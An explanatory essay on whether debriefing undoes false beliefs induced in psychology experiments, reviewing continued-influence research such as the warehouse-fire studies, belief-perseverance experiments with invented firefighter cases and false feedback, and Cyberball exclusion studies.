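# Debriefing after experiments that induce false beliefs: how well it works and what it can justify

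## What is debriefing meant to undo?

In a debriefing, researchers tell participants after a study what it was for and which of the things they heard in it were false. Athabasca University's *Principle H*, a teaching page on research ethics, gives a textbook definition in which debriefing should increase participants' understanding and remove any harmful effects of deception. Psychologists have long used deception in their studies. In *Psychology researchers aren’t paying enough attention to debriefing their participants*, Jarrett (2010) recalls that people in Milgram's obedience studies thought they were giving someone electric shocks, and that people in Asch's conformity studies thought everyone else in the room misjudged the length of a line. Those false beliefs were about the experiment itself and were mostly irrelevant once it ended. A large body of more recent work induces false beliefs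 about matters outside the laboratory, such as vaccines, elections or the participants' own childhoods, and people can still hold those beliefs after they leave.

In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) describe one such experiment, which they ran in Ireland in May 2020. Readers of a news website signed up without learning that the study concerned misinformation. Each read six short news items about COVID-19, four of them true and two invented by the researchers. One invented story reported that the programmers behind the Irish health service's contact-tracing app had earlier worked with Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy notorious for its use of Facebook users' data. Of the readers who saw this story and took part in a later follow-up, about 28 per cent rated it on the "true" side of a scale from definitely false to definitely true. The story also reduced people's willingness to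 download the app by about 5 per cent. At the end of the session, the researchers showed each reader the two false stories again, explained that they had made them up, and said there was no known link between the app and the firm.

A person arrives with no view about who wrote an app, forms a false one, and then hears the truth. Whether hearing the truth puts them back where they started is an empirical question, and much of research ethics depends on the answer.

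Researchers expose participants to false claims to learn what those claims cause. People who happen to read a false story differ in many ways from people who do not, so comparing the two groups shows little about the story's effect. The researcher has to decide at random who reads it. For this reason, *Best practices for ethical conduct of misinformation research* (Greene, de Saint Laurent and colleagues, 2022) treats exposing people to false claims as necessary for understanding what misinformation does, and sometimes for designing ways to counter it. The researcher also cannot announce the falsehood beforehand. *What happens after debriefing?* (Greenspan and Loftus, 2021) points out that participants who knew about it would no longer show its true effect.

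The same method applies to text written by a language model. To find out whether AI-written news stories deceive readers, or how far an AI system's arguments shift opinion, researchers must show people the text and measure what they believe afterwards. If false text persuades them, some participants will leave with a false belief.

### Four purposes, one of which concerns the belief

Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, quotes a list of four purposes of debriefing from an earlier article by Sommers and Miller:

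- to remove false beliefs and give participants the truth they are owed, a step known as dehoaxing;
- to relieve any distress;
- to justify the deception, so that investigators answer for it to the people they deceived;
- to let participants withdraw their data, which restores some of the autonomy that the deception took from them.

In a 1977 article that Greene and colleagues summarise, Tesch instead distinguished three functions of debriefing: ethical, educational (participants, often students, learn something about research) and methodological (the researcher finds out whether people took the experiment as intended). *Debriefing and accountability in deceptive research* (2008) emphasises the third item in Sommers and Miller's list and includes an apology in its account of debriefing.

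Only dehoaxing can repair the harm that a false belief does. Suppose that the app story never upset its reader, that she accepts the researchers' reasons for deceiving her, and that she withdraws her data anyway. She may still think that the app's programmers came from Cambridge Analytica, and she may still leave the app off her phone. Withdrawal changes the researchers' dataset but not her beliefs. Relieving distress would not change them either, because a person can hold a false belief without being distressed by it.

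The other three purposes may help indirectly, by making the dehoaxing work. Participants at a debriefing have just learned that the experimenter misled them, and Greenspan and Loftus cite an old worry that they will suspect the debriefing is a second trick. A frank account of why the deception was necessary might make the correction easier to believe.

Um argues that dehoaxing, even when it explains everything, cannot give participants back the opportunity to decline. They can forgive the deception or put up with it afterwards, but it is too late for them to consent or refuse. If Um is right, a study could wrong its participants even if debriefing corrected every false belief it induced. This objection concerns consent, so it does not depend on whether the deception causes lasting harm.

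### The safeguard argument

The usual defence of these experiments runs roughly as follows:

1. The research is valuable, and it cannot be done without inducing a false belief.
2. Debriefing restores participants to the state they were in before the study.
3. People who are back in that state have suffered no lasting harm.
4. So the research does no lasting harm, and its value is enough to justify it.

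Researchers rarely state this argument explicitly, but they rely on it. *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions* (Miketta, 2018) describes debriefing as psychologists' usual way out of the dilemma of wanting to use harmful manipulations without harming anyone. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (Clayton, Porter and colleagues, 2024) likewise notes that studies end with a debriefing on the assumption that it will eliminate the effects of exposure.

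The American Political Science Association's 2020 guidelines define misinformation as a form of deception in which researchers give participants false information about the state of the world. *Misinformation in experimental political science* discusses these guidelines and argues that the practice damages inferences as well as ethics, and that researchers would do better to tell the truth. Greene and colleagues recommend using fictional material or low-risk topics where the research question allows it, but accept that sometimes it does not.

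The third premise is almost obviously true when a participant holds a false belief for twenty minutes and then loses it. It is less certain when the participant holds the belief for longer, or acts on it or passes it on to someone else before losing it. It also doesn't apply to people who never reach the debriefing. Greene and colleagues single out two-part online studies, where a substantial number of people may see the false claims in the first part and never come back for the second.

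Most of the doubt concerns the second premise. According to Greene and colleagues, Tesch noted in 1977 that dehoaxing assumes "magical undoing". The participant's mind is supposed to return to its earlier condition once the researcher retracts the false claim. Research outside the ethics literature gives a specific reason to doubt this. Corrected misinformation tends to go on affecting memory and reasoning (the continued influence effect), even in people who remember the correction.

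The professional codes require researchers only to try to correct false beliefs. In the American Psychological Association's 1982 wording, which Athabasca University reproduces, the investigator "attempts to remove any misconceptions that may have arisen". A researcher can fully meet this requirement even if participants leave still believing the story, but the second premise of the safeguard argument is true only if the attempt succeeds.

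Few researchers check whether it does. Greene and colleagues reviewed 346 articles, published between 2016 and 2021, whose authors had shown people misinformation that could affect real beliefs. About 27 per cent of the articles reported any debriefing, and a single one reported measuring whether the debriefing had worked. Some of this is poor reporting. When the reviewers wrote to the articles' authors, those who replied said they had debriefed participants in 73 per cent of cases, though even they had measured the effect in only about 4 per cent. (Authors who took the trouble to reply may well be the more careful ones.)

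### The residual effect

Testing the second premise requires a number for what is left over. Call it the residual effect:

*residual effect = average belief among people who saw the false claim and then received the debriefing − average belief among people who never saw the claim*

"Belief" here can be a rating of how true the claim is, the share of people who accept it, or a closely related attitude. A residual effect of zero means the debriefed group's average belief is the same as it would have been without the study. A positive value means some of the false belief remains, and a negative value means the debriefed group is more sceptical of the claim than people who never encountered it.

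An experiment by Clayton and colleagues shows how this works. They repeated an earlier study of misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines and assigned people at random to three groups. One group saw the misinformation and answered questions about vaccines before any debriefing. A second saw the misinformation, then a standard debriefing (a short statement that some of the content was false, with little detail), and then answered the questions. The third saw harmless placebo material and answered them. Compared with the placebo group:

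| Group | Difference in vaccine hesitancy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, no debriefing yet | +14.3 percentage points | 3.6 |
| Misinformation, then standard debriefing | +8.4 percentage points | 2.9 |

After debriefing, 8.4 points of the effect remained, nearly three fifths of the original. The estimated reduction from debriefing was 5.9 points, with a standard error of 3.6, so the researchers could not rule out that debriefing had done nothing.

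Without the placebo group, the study could only have compared hesitancy with and without the debriefing. Hesitancy was 5.9 points lower with it, and in a larger sample that difference might have led the researchers to conclude that debriefing works. It would have worked in the sense of reducing hesitancy. But the second premise is that debriefing returns people to their starting point, and the drop alone doesn't show how much further hesitancy would have to fall to get there. The relevant comparison is with what the participants would believe now if they had never taken part. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers have to estimate it from a randomly chosen group that never saw the claim.

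Beliefs can also change for reasons other than the debriefing, which is a further problem with measuring the same people before and after it. In the Irish study, participants gave the invented stories an average truth rating of 28.9 out of 100 in the first session and 18.9 a week after the debriefing, a fall of ten points. But in the later session they gave only 22.1 to invented stories they were reading for the first time. That is about seven points below the first-session average, though the debriefing had never mentioned those stories. Greene and Murphy think the debriefing had made people warier of news items in general. A week of real pandemic news could also have contributed.

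Complete disbelief is the wrong target as well. In that follow-up session between 2 and 10 per cent of people, depending on the story, said they remembered the events in an invented story that they had never seen before. A researcher who counted every such answer as a failed debriefing would be blaming the experiment for mistakes that people make without its help. (First-time readers are an imperfect comparison group here, since they had received a debriefing about other stories the week before. The placebo group in the vaccine experiment had not.)

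The residual effect is an average, so it can be zero even if some participants keep the false belief, as long as others overreact and become too sceptical. It can also hide effects in subgroups. When Clayton and colleagues repeated a study of false claims about election fraud, they found no effect of the claims in the full sample, but among Republicans the debriefing failed on several measures. So although the second premise implies a residual effect of zero, finding one does not prove the premise.

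### Beliefs about the world, about oneself and about one's past

Experimenters induce false beliefs of three kinds, which differ in the harm they can do and in how a participant might check them.

The app story produces a false belief about the world. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* describes another example, in which participants read a summary of an invented study and the invented cases of two firefighters, all suggesting that liking risk is associated with success as a firefighter. A participant who doubts the debriefing can often look up the facts. How much harm the belief does depends on its subject, and some of the harm may fall on others, as when a person who has come to distrust a vaccine repeats the false claim about it.

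False feedback gives people beliefs about themselves. In a 1975 experiment by Ross and colleagues, summarised by Greenspan and Loftus, people did an unfamiliar task and were then told that they had done better than the average student, worse, or about as well. The experimenters had assigned this feedback at random, but its effect persisted in people who were told so in a standard debriefing. Participants could not check how well they had done, because their only evidence came from the experimenters, who had just admitted to lying about it.

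With this kind of belief, dehoaxing also becomes hard to separate from relieving distress. Miketta studied negative feedback designed to threaten people's self-worth, and a virtual ball game in which fictitious players left the participant out. Someone may fully accept that the players did not exist and still feel rejected. *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You*, on the same kind of exclusion, warns that researchers may be wrong to trust debriefing to restore participants' earlier well-being.

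The remaining kind concerns one's own past. In *Unringing the bell*, Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) followed 123 people through a procedure in which a relative, usually the mother, supplied details of the participant's childhood. The researchers used the details to invent an event, getting lost in a shopping centre at the age of five, and interviewed the participant about it twice. They point out that such a memory might damage someone's trust in a parent. The obvious person to ask about it is the relative who helped construct the story. The comparison with people who never heard the suggestion matters here too, since some children really do get lost in shops. In discussing a similar experiment, the researchers allow that a few participants may have been recalling a real event that their parents had forgotten, in which case the debriefing would have told them something false.

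After debriefing, people can stop believing that a past event happened but still seem to remember it. Psychologists call this a nonbelieved memory. Greenspan and Loftus quote a participant in another study who accepted, after the debriefing, that he had never ridden in a hot air balloon as a child, but added, "But I really still have images of the balloon." Greene and colleagues consider this much less troubling than a persistent false belief, citing evidence that people act more on what they believe than on what they only seem to remember. The residual effect defined above counts only beliefs, so by that measure this participant's debriefing succeeded completely.

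## Why do corrected claims keep influencing people?

Much of what psychologists know about the continued influence effect comes from experiments that use a story about a fire in a stationery warehouse. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow wrote the story for a 1988 experiment, and *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994) made it the standard test. Readers have no stake in the story, and nearly all of them notice and remember the correction, but their answers to questions about the fire still differ from those of people who never read the false claim.

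### The warehouse fire

In one experiment, participants read a booklet of 13 short messages about a warehouse fire, one to a page, and may not turn back. An alarm comes in at night, and the fire captain suspects a short circuit in the wiring of a closet. In the fifth message, a police investigator passes on reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders before the fire. Other messages describe thick, oily smoke, intense heat, explosions and toxic fumes. Later the investigator sends a second message saying that the closet had actually been empty.

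In *Memory and Discredited Information*, a conference paper that preceded the article, Johnson and Seifert (1992) divided 64 Michigan undergraduates into three groups. One group read the correction straight after the false message, and another read it near the end, as the twelfth message. The control group read in the fifth message that the closet was empty and was never told about any paint or gas. Everyone then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and filled in a questionnaire. The questionnaire had ten questions about facts in the messages, ten that required inferences (such as what could have caused the explosions), and two at the end to check whether the student had noticed a correction.

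A coder who did not know which group each student was in scored the answers. An answer counted as a "negligence" inference if it fitted the idea that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials. Other reasonable answers, such as that stored paper fed the fire, went into a "supplies" category. The coder also counted every mention of paint or gas that the student did not go on to deny.

| Average per student | Negligence inferences | Supplies inferences | Mentions of paint or gas |
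|---|---|---|---|
| Never heard of paint or gas | 1.3 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Correction in the next message | 4.0 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Correction near the end | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

The control group made 1.3 negligence inferences per student, since oily smoke and explosions suggest paint and gas to some people unprompted. Subtracting that baseline, as in the residual effect, leaves between two and three extra negligence inferences per student after the correction. Forgetting does not explain the difference. Everyone in the late-correction group and 91 per cent of the other corrected group recalled the correction, and the pattern stayed the same when Johnson and Seifert left out the students who had not.

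Someone can remember that the closet was empty and still blame the gas cylinders because the inference questions are about what caused the explosions, not what was in the closet. Gas cylinders readily come to mind as something that explodes, and a student who remembers the investigator's second message may not check the idea against it. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, found that 64.5 per cent of the students in one experiment mentioned the paint or gas at least once without denying it, but only 13.1 per cent named them when asked directly what was responsible for the fire. A residual effect calculated from stated beliefs could therefore be close to zero even though the claim still affects people's reasoning.

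The scoring may also overstate the effect. Bush, Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *The Implications of Corrections*, list "They thought oil and paint cans" among the answers counted as negligence inferences, but a student could write that while fully accepting the correction. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, point out that participants may name the paint because they cannot think of another cause, or because it is the only cause mentioned and they assume the experimenter wants that answer.

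In a French replication, *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) avoided open answers by having 44 people divide ten points among four possible answers to each of six questions. One answer in each set matched the false claim, so spreading the points evenly would give those answers 15 points in total. People who had never read the claim gave them 15.8 on average, and people who had read both the claim and the correction gave them 21.7. The effect replicated, but the difference of 0.69 standard deviations is less than half the 1.52 found in the 1994 experiment, and the estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.08 to 1.29.

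### Competing explanations

Faulty editing, an older explanation, cannot be the only cause. According to this theory, a reader draws conclusions from the false claim before the correction arrives (the smoke was oily because of the paint), and the correction removes the claim but not all of those conclusions. If this were the only cause, a correction in the very next message should work much better than a late one, because the reader has had almost no time to draw conclusions. In the experiment, the early correction worked no better. The students seem to have kept drawing new inferences from the paint and gas after learning that there weren't any. With about 21 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for early correction.

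Johnson and Seifert argue that a bare denial leaves a gap in the reader's mental model of the event, a connected account of what led to what. Without the paint and gas, nothing in that account explains the explosions and fumes, so the reader goes back to the discredited materials. The theory predicts that a claim will persist only if it explained something, and that a replacement cause will weaken its influence.

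Their 1993 experiments tested both predictions. In one, some students read that the paint and gas were on sale in a shop across the street from the warehouse, where they could hardly have caused the fire. Eighty per cent of these students could later say what the shop sold, but they averaged only 1.13 inferences involving such materials. Students who read that the materials were in the closet averaged 3.88 without a correction and 3.40 with one. In the other experiment, some students read that the closet was empty and that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums. They averaged 2.60 inferences about the volatile materials. Students who read only a denial averaged 4.14, and those who read only about the arson evidence averaged 2.10.

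Giving people a better explanation changes what they think happened more than it changes what comes to mind. Students who were given arson as an alternative explanation adopted it, but they still mentioned the paint or gas 3.25 times on average, almost as often as everyone else who had read about them. The arson-only group mentioned them 0.29 times.

Other researchers think the failure happens when people answer questions. On the selective retrieval account, people store both the claim and the correction in memory but sometimes retrieve the claim alone. High recall of the correction is compatible with this, because the questionnaires ask about the correction directly, and a person may remember it then but not when thinking about explosions. If the account is right, anything that makes the correction easier to remember should reduce the claim's influence. The arson experiment fits this prediction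 poorly. Students who received the alternative relied on the false claim less than those who received the bare denial, even though fewer of them recalled the correction (75 per cent against 95 per cent).

Familiarity may also help corrected claims keep their influence. In one experiment, people read a list of names, including Sebastian Weisdorf, and learned that none of them was famous. Immediately afterwards, they could tell that Weisdorf was not famous because they remembered him from the list. A day later, they were more likely to judge him famous than if they had never read his name. The name still felt familiar, but they had forgotten why. If corrected claims work the same way, they should regain influence over time, and repeating them should increase that influence, even when the repetition is part of the correction.

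Laurent and colleagues discuss a 2019 experiment by Connor Desai and Reimers that bears on whether a correction can spread a claim by repeating it. The control group read the correction but not the original claim. The correction mentioned a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas, and the control group later mentioned these materials as often as people who had read both messages. Connor Desai and Reimers thought the correction itself had given the control group the idea. Laurent and colleagues reply that the correction could equally have worked completely in the other group. A third group that read neither message would have settled the question. Familiarity alone cannot explain the result for the shop across the street, though, because those students remembered the paint and gas but made little use of them.

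The reader may also never integrate the correction with the claim, remembering it as one more fact about the investigation without changing her model of the fire. This theory is close to the gap theory, and Connor Desai and Reimers treat the two together as "model updating", but the two theories call for different corrections. The reader needs a new cause if the problem is a gap, but only needs to notice the conflict if the problem is poor integration. In that case, putting the correction next to the claim, or adding detail about why the claim is wrong, should help. The 1992 experiment found no benefit from putting the claim and correction side by side.

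Bush and colleagues instead treat a correction as part of a conversation between the person who issues it and the person who reads it. Listeners normally assume that speakers have good reason for what they say and that what they mention is relevant. Someone who makes a claim and then withdraws it without explanation seems to have violated one of these assumptions. A listener can still believe that the speaker acted in good faith by supposing that the claim had some truth to it. This theory predicts that a correction will work better if it explains how the claim came about.

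More than one of these theories could be true. The gap theory has the best direct evidence, because the 1993 experiments varied the claim's causal role while keeping its content the same. But those experiments used a single story and groups of about twenty students.

### How much influence remains on average?

Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants. They concluded that corrections do not entirely remove the effect of misinformation, but the average remaining effect was small, a correlation of −.05 (p = .045), or roughly 0.1 standard deviations. The p-value implies a 95 per cent interval for the correlation from about −.10 to just below zero.

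An earlier meta-analysis of 52 results from 6,878 people had arrived at something far larger. Misinformation shifted beliefs by 2.4 to 3.1 standard deviations, and 0.75 to 1.06 persisted after debunking, or about a third. The two estimates of what persists differ by a factor of nearly ten. Some of the gap probably comes from the mix of studies, since the effect varies greatly with the material. Connor Desai and Reimers ran the warehouse story alongside a new one with the same structure, in which a van crashes and a report that the driver had been drinking turns out to be wrong. After a simple correction, 65 per cent of the warehouse readers acknowledged the correction but still used the false claim at least once. For the van crash the figure was 22 per cent. (Each group had only about 20 people.)

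The two meta-analyses point to different conditions that make corrections less effective. In Walter and Tukachinsky's data, corrections worked better when they were coherent and agreed with the audience's worldview, and worse when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had encountered it several times, or when time passed before the correction. The familiarity theory predicts the effect of repetition. The effect of delay does not fit well with the 1992 experiment, but the pooled data cover many more people. The earlier meta-analysis found that false claims persisted more strongly in people who had thought up reasons to support them. Unexpectedly, it also found that detailed debunking was associated with both larger corrections and more persistence.

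*How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) reports how much corrections lower belief, which is different from how much influence remains afterwards. The average reduction across 65 results was r = .35. It was .48 for misinformation that researchers had constructed but only .14 for misinformation already in circulation. Political claims (.15) were harder to correct than health claims (.27). The app story from the Irish study was constructed, so it belongs to a kind that is easier to correct than the real rumours about vaccines or elections that an experiment might show people.

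Researchers disagree even about how well corrections of scientific claims work on average. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend their meta-analysis against Butler and colleagues, who argue that such corrections are effective. The meta-analysis pooled studies of continued influence with studies of debunking, belief updating and belief perseverance. Only some of these designs compare corrected people with people who never saw the claim, so the pooled results do not all measure the influence that remains after a correction.

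### What reduces the effect

Warning people beforehand helps if the warning is specific. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that participants who first read a detailed account of the continued influence effect relied less on the retracted information, but still more than if they had never seen it. A general reminder that the media do not always check their facts had a smaller effect. In Walter and Murphy's averages, refuting a claim afterwards worked better (.38) than warning people in advance (.16). Researchers measuring the effects of a false claim can seldom give a specific warning.

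Bush and colleagues used the warehouse story to test explanations of the error, with 116 students in six groups. One group never heard of the paint and gas, and another heard of them but saw no correction. The last column shows how much of the difference between these two groups remained after each correction.

| What students read about the paint and gas | Negligence inferences | Effect remaining |
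|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | none |
| They were in the closet (no correction) | 4.05 | 100% |
| Correction: the closet was empty | 2.16 | 44% |
| Correction: the closet was empty, and there had never been paint or gas anywhere on the premises | 3.16 | 73% |
| Correction: a truckers' strike had stopped the delivery | 1.74 | 31% |
| Correction: the closet held coffee and soda cans | 1.85 | 34% |

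The two corrections with explanations did significantly better than the two bare denials combined, but much of that advantage arose because the emphatic denial did poorly. Students given an explanation made on average only about 0.4 fewer inferences than those given the simple denial, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of about 19. The 44 per cent figure is no more reliable, since a bare denial had almost no effect in the 1993 arson experiment (4.14 inferences, against 4.32 with no correction).

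Connor Desai and Reimers tried a more explicit explanation. They presented the warehouse story as a series of tweets to 365 Americans. Some read only that the report was false, some that it was an honest mistake, and some that it was a deliberate lie. All three corrections cut references to the false claim to about a third of the uncorrected level, and neither explanation improved on the simple correction. People who learned of a mistake made 0.89 times as many references as people who received the simple correction (interval 0.56 to 1.32), and people who learned of a lie made 1.05 times as many (0.66 to 1.47). The second experiment, which added the van crash, also found no advantage. The intervals are wide enough that explanations could still have a useful benefit. The study also had no group that never saw the claim, so the remaining influence can't be measured.

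These results may differ because the explanations were about different things. The strike and the coffee cans give the reader information about the closet, which helps her revise her picture of the event. Learning that the report was a lie or a mistake gives her information about the person who made it, but leaves the explosions as puzzling as before. Connor Desai and Reimers similarly suggest that a physical explanation of the error might succeed where a social one did not. On present evidence, a true alternative cause is the better remedy where one exists.

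### The backfire claim

Some researchers have claimed that corrections can even strengthen the beliefs they target. In 2010, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction of the claim that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction believed the claim more than conservatives who read no correction. The finding became famous, but others have found it hard to reproduce. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 participants and found none that backfired.

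A correction backfires when people who receive it believe the claim more than people who saw the claim and received no correction. In the warehouse story, both denials left fewer negligence inferences than no correction, so neither backfired. The emphatic denial left more of these inferences than the simple one (3.16 against 2.16), but that difference was only marginal (p = .10). Walter and Murphy's averages for corrections are positive even for politics. Those averages could still hide backfire in some small group, but there is little reason to think that corrections usually strengthen false beliefs, and they are more likely to reduce them too little.

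### When the source admits the falsehood

To accept a news correction, readers have to believe one statement about the world over another. In the warehouse story, both statements come from the same investigator, who never says how the mistaken report arose, so a reader might reasonably suspect that it had some basis. A debriefing like the one in the Irish study removes that reason to keep believing the story, because the researchers admit that they made it up.

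There are several reasons to expect a debriefing to work better than a news correction. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the misinformation, as they do in a debriefing. A debriefing at the end of a single session comes soon after the claim, so the false belief has had little time to become established. It can also explain why the researchers made the claim, a question that Bush and colleagues think a bare denial leaves unanswered.

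However, readers who learned that the warehouse report was a deliberate lie did no better than readers who learned only that it was false. Connor Desai and Reimers also describe a 2011 experiment by Green and Donahue in which people read a report and then learned either that its author had made it up or that there had been a mix-up. They thought worse of the author who lied, but the report continued to influence their beliefs equally in both cases. Many debriefings also offer nothing to replace the false claim. Telling someone that there is no known link between an app's programmers and Cambridge Analytica does not tell her who the programmers were. That may hardly matter if she had never wondered, but it could matter a good deal if the claim had given her an explanation for something she already distrusted.

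In nearly all of these experiments, a character in a story or the story's author retracts the claim, rather than an experimenter who admits to having deceived participants about the real world. Psychologists have studied such admissions mainly in research on belief perseverance, where participants learn that the experimenter invented the evidence for what they now believe.

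## Do beliefs survive when experimenters admit they invented the evidence?

In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates, across two experiments, to tell authentic suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity and empathy. The experimenters gave them false scores, choosing at random who would be told she had succeeded and who would be told she had failed, and admitted this in the debriefing. Participants understood and accepted this, but those told they had succeeded still rated their ability more highly, and expected to do better in future, than those told they had failed.

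Vanity cannot fully explain this belief perseverance. In the second experiment, observers with no stake in the participant's score watched her do the task and overheard the debriefing, yet they also kept judging her by the discredited score.

Ross and colleagues also compared two kinds of debriefing. In an outcome debriefing, people learn that the feedback was false and determined by chance. In a process debriefing, they also learn that such beliefs tend to persist, and why. According to Greenspan and Loftus's summary, the process debriefing was better at removing the influence of the false scores. A participant who learns only that her score was random has to work out how much it shaped her current opinion of her abilities, while one who gets the process debriefing is warned that it probably had some effect. She may also infer from the warning which answers would seem sensible, so part of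 the improvement could be in what people reported rather than in what they believed.

### Explanations that outlive the evidence

One proposal is that people go on trusting a score they know to be random because they have already explained it to themselves, and they keep the explanation. Someone who hears that she is good at spotting fake suicide notes might recall that her friends confide in her. That memory is true, so it still seems to be evidence of empathy after she learns that the score was random.

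Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested this proposal with a belief about the world. They gave Stanford undergraduates case studies of two firefighters, one successful and one not, with each man's supposed answers to a test of risk preference. The successful firefighter was the risk-taker for half of the students and the cautious one for the other half. In the first experiment, every student who read the cases wrote a page explaining the relationship. The experimenters then debriefed two thirds of these students in writing, explaining that they had made up information to fit whichever relationship they had assigned and did not know the true one.

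Everyone then gave their own opinion of what percentage of a successful firefighter's choices would be risky, and what percentage of an unsuccessful firefighter's would be. The table shows the first estimate minus the second, so a positive number means the students thought successful firefighters took more risks.

| What the two cases suggested | No debriefing | After debriefing | Never saw the outcomes |
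|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-takers do better | +51.8 | +36.0 | +25.5 |
| Cautious people do better | −14.2 | −1.3 | +25.5 |

After the debriefing, students who had read about a successful cautious firefighter saw almost no relationship between risk-taking and success. This looks like a return to neutrality, but students who had never learned how the firefighters turned out were not neutral. They expected successful firefighters to take more risks, by 25.5 points. The residual effect is therefore −26.8 points, about two thirds of the original effect. In the group that had read about a successful risk-taker it is +10.5 points, about two fifths of the original. (The comparison students attended separate sessions, so chance did not decide who was in that group.)

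Anderson and colleagues write that the students' theories survived "virtually intact", a stronger claim than their averages support. The debriefing closed over 40 per cent of the gap between the two groups on this measure, and nearly 30 per cent on the other two. The reduction was not statistically significant, but each undebriefed group had only ten students, too few to show that the debriefing had no effect.

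The second experiment varied whether students wrote an explanation. Sixty students completed it, ten in each of six groups. This time, the experimenters said in the debriefing that they had invented everything about both firefighters' test answers and careers. The table shows the difference between students who had read opposite cases, with the share of that difference that remained after debriefing in brackets.

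| Measure | No explanation, no debriefing | Explanation, then debriefing | No explanation, then debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gap in risky choices, in points | 111.4 | 74.3 (67%) | 53.5 (48%) |
| The same gap on new test questions, in points | 80.6 | 67.6 (84%) | 36.0 (45%) |
| Predicted success of four new trainees, on a scale from −4 to +4 | 5.2 | 3.8 (73%) | 0.8 (15%) |

Writing an explanation left more of the belief in place on all three measures, and the effect was significant when the researchers combined them. Students who wrote no explanation still kept part of the belief, so the belief can persist without one, though these students may have explained the cases to themselves as they read.

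The content of the explanations also seems to have mattered. In the first experiment, some students gave a general reason, such as that a cautious firefighter stands by while people die, while others just restated what the two cases showed. Beliefs persisted more after debriefing among students who gave a general reason, as the proposal predicts, since such a reason does not depend on the cases. In the second experiment, where half as many students wrote explanations, the correlation was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

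However, no group in the experiment wrote an explanation and then answered without a debriefing. The results therefore can't show whether explaining a relationship makes a belief harder to remove or just makes it stronger to begin with, so that more is left after the same reduction. Later work offers some separate support for the proposal. *Correction of misinformation* (Siebert and Siebert, 2021) describes a 1982 experiment in which Anderson asked people, after the retraction, to explain why the opposite relationship might hold. Their original belief then persisted less. If people cling to a belief because they can explain it, an equally good explanation of the opposite should weaken it.

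Disbelief in the debriefing is unlikely to explain why the beliefs survived. In final interviews, all the students could describe the debriefing accurately, and none suspected it was false. They thought the relationship they had examined was the real one. One student who had read about the successful risk-taker warned the experimenters about the other half of their study, saying "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

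Anderson and colleagues concede that a student like this need not be irrational. Reading two invented cases might remind her of sound reasons why firefighters need to take risks, and those reasons are still sound after the debriefing. But students who read the opposite cases became equally convinced of the opposite, and they cannot all be right. For research ethics, it makes little difference whether each student reasoned well, because the experimenters still sent people away with opinions about firefighters that depended on random assignment.

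### Advance warnings and tests that still look valid

In 1985, Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff told people that the feedback they were about to receive would be false, and it still affected how those people judged themselves. They never had reason to trust the feedback, so the effect cannot be left over from explanations they came up with while they trusted it. Perhaps hearing "you did badly" brings past failures to mind whether or not people believe it. Similarly, in the warehouse-fire experiments, a correction in the very next message worked no better than a late one. People who agree in advance to some unspecified deception know less than Wegner's participants did, so their agreement is unlikely to protect their beliefs.

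In 2007, McFarland, Cheam and Buehler proposed a simpler explanation, that people keep their false beliefs partly because the usual debriefing is incomplete. Experimenters tell a participant that her score was false, but not that the test was fake too. She may reasonably assume that she took a real test of social perceptiveness and just doesn't know her result. She still has an impression of how well she did, which the false score has probably influenced. As long as she thinks the test is valid, that impression seems like evidence of her ability.

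McFarland and colleagues' revised outcome debriefing adds a sentence or two telling participants that the test, like the scores, was not real and measured nothing. *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* reports that they compared the two versions, again using suicide notes, and that the revised one more effectively eliminated the influence of the scores. This result makes the 1975 findings less puzzling, because some of those participants may have been drawing a fair conclusion from what the experimenters had told them.

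Incomplete debriefing cannot fully explain why beliefs persist, though. In the second firefighter experiment, the researchers withdrew all the evidence about both men, yet much of the belief remained. Even without that evidence, real firefighters' attitude to risk may well affect how they do, whereas the test of social perceptiveness was entirely invented.

### Exclusion from a game

By 2024 the revised outcome debriefing had a reputation as the most effective kind available. Miketta and her colleague Malte Friese doubted that it would work after something more hurtful than a poor score on the suicide-note task, a skill few people consider important to who they are. In *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* they tested it with Cyberball, a virtual ball-tossing game that over 200 published studies have used to make people feel left out. A student plays for about four minutes with two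 others who are supposedly at other universities, but a computer script controls both. Included players get the ball a third of the time, while excluded players get it only twice, at the start.

The researchers ran two studies, with 85 and 92 students. In each, half of the students reported their mood before the debriefing and half after. In the debriefing, students learned that the other players and their universities did not exist, that the computer had followed a script, and that who was excluded had been chosen at random. Before continuing, every student had to confirm that they fully understood this and that nobody had actually excluded them.

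| Excluded compared with included players, both studies combined | Before debriefing | After debriefing |
|---|---|---|
| Positive mood, in standard deviations | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| Negative mood, in standard deviations | +0.77 | +0.67 |

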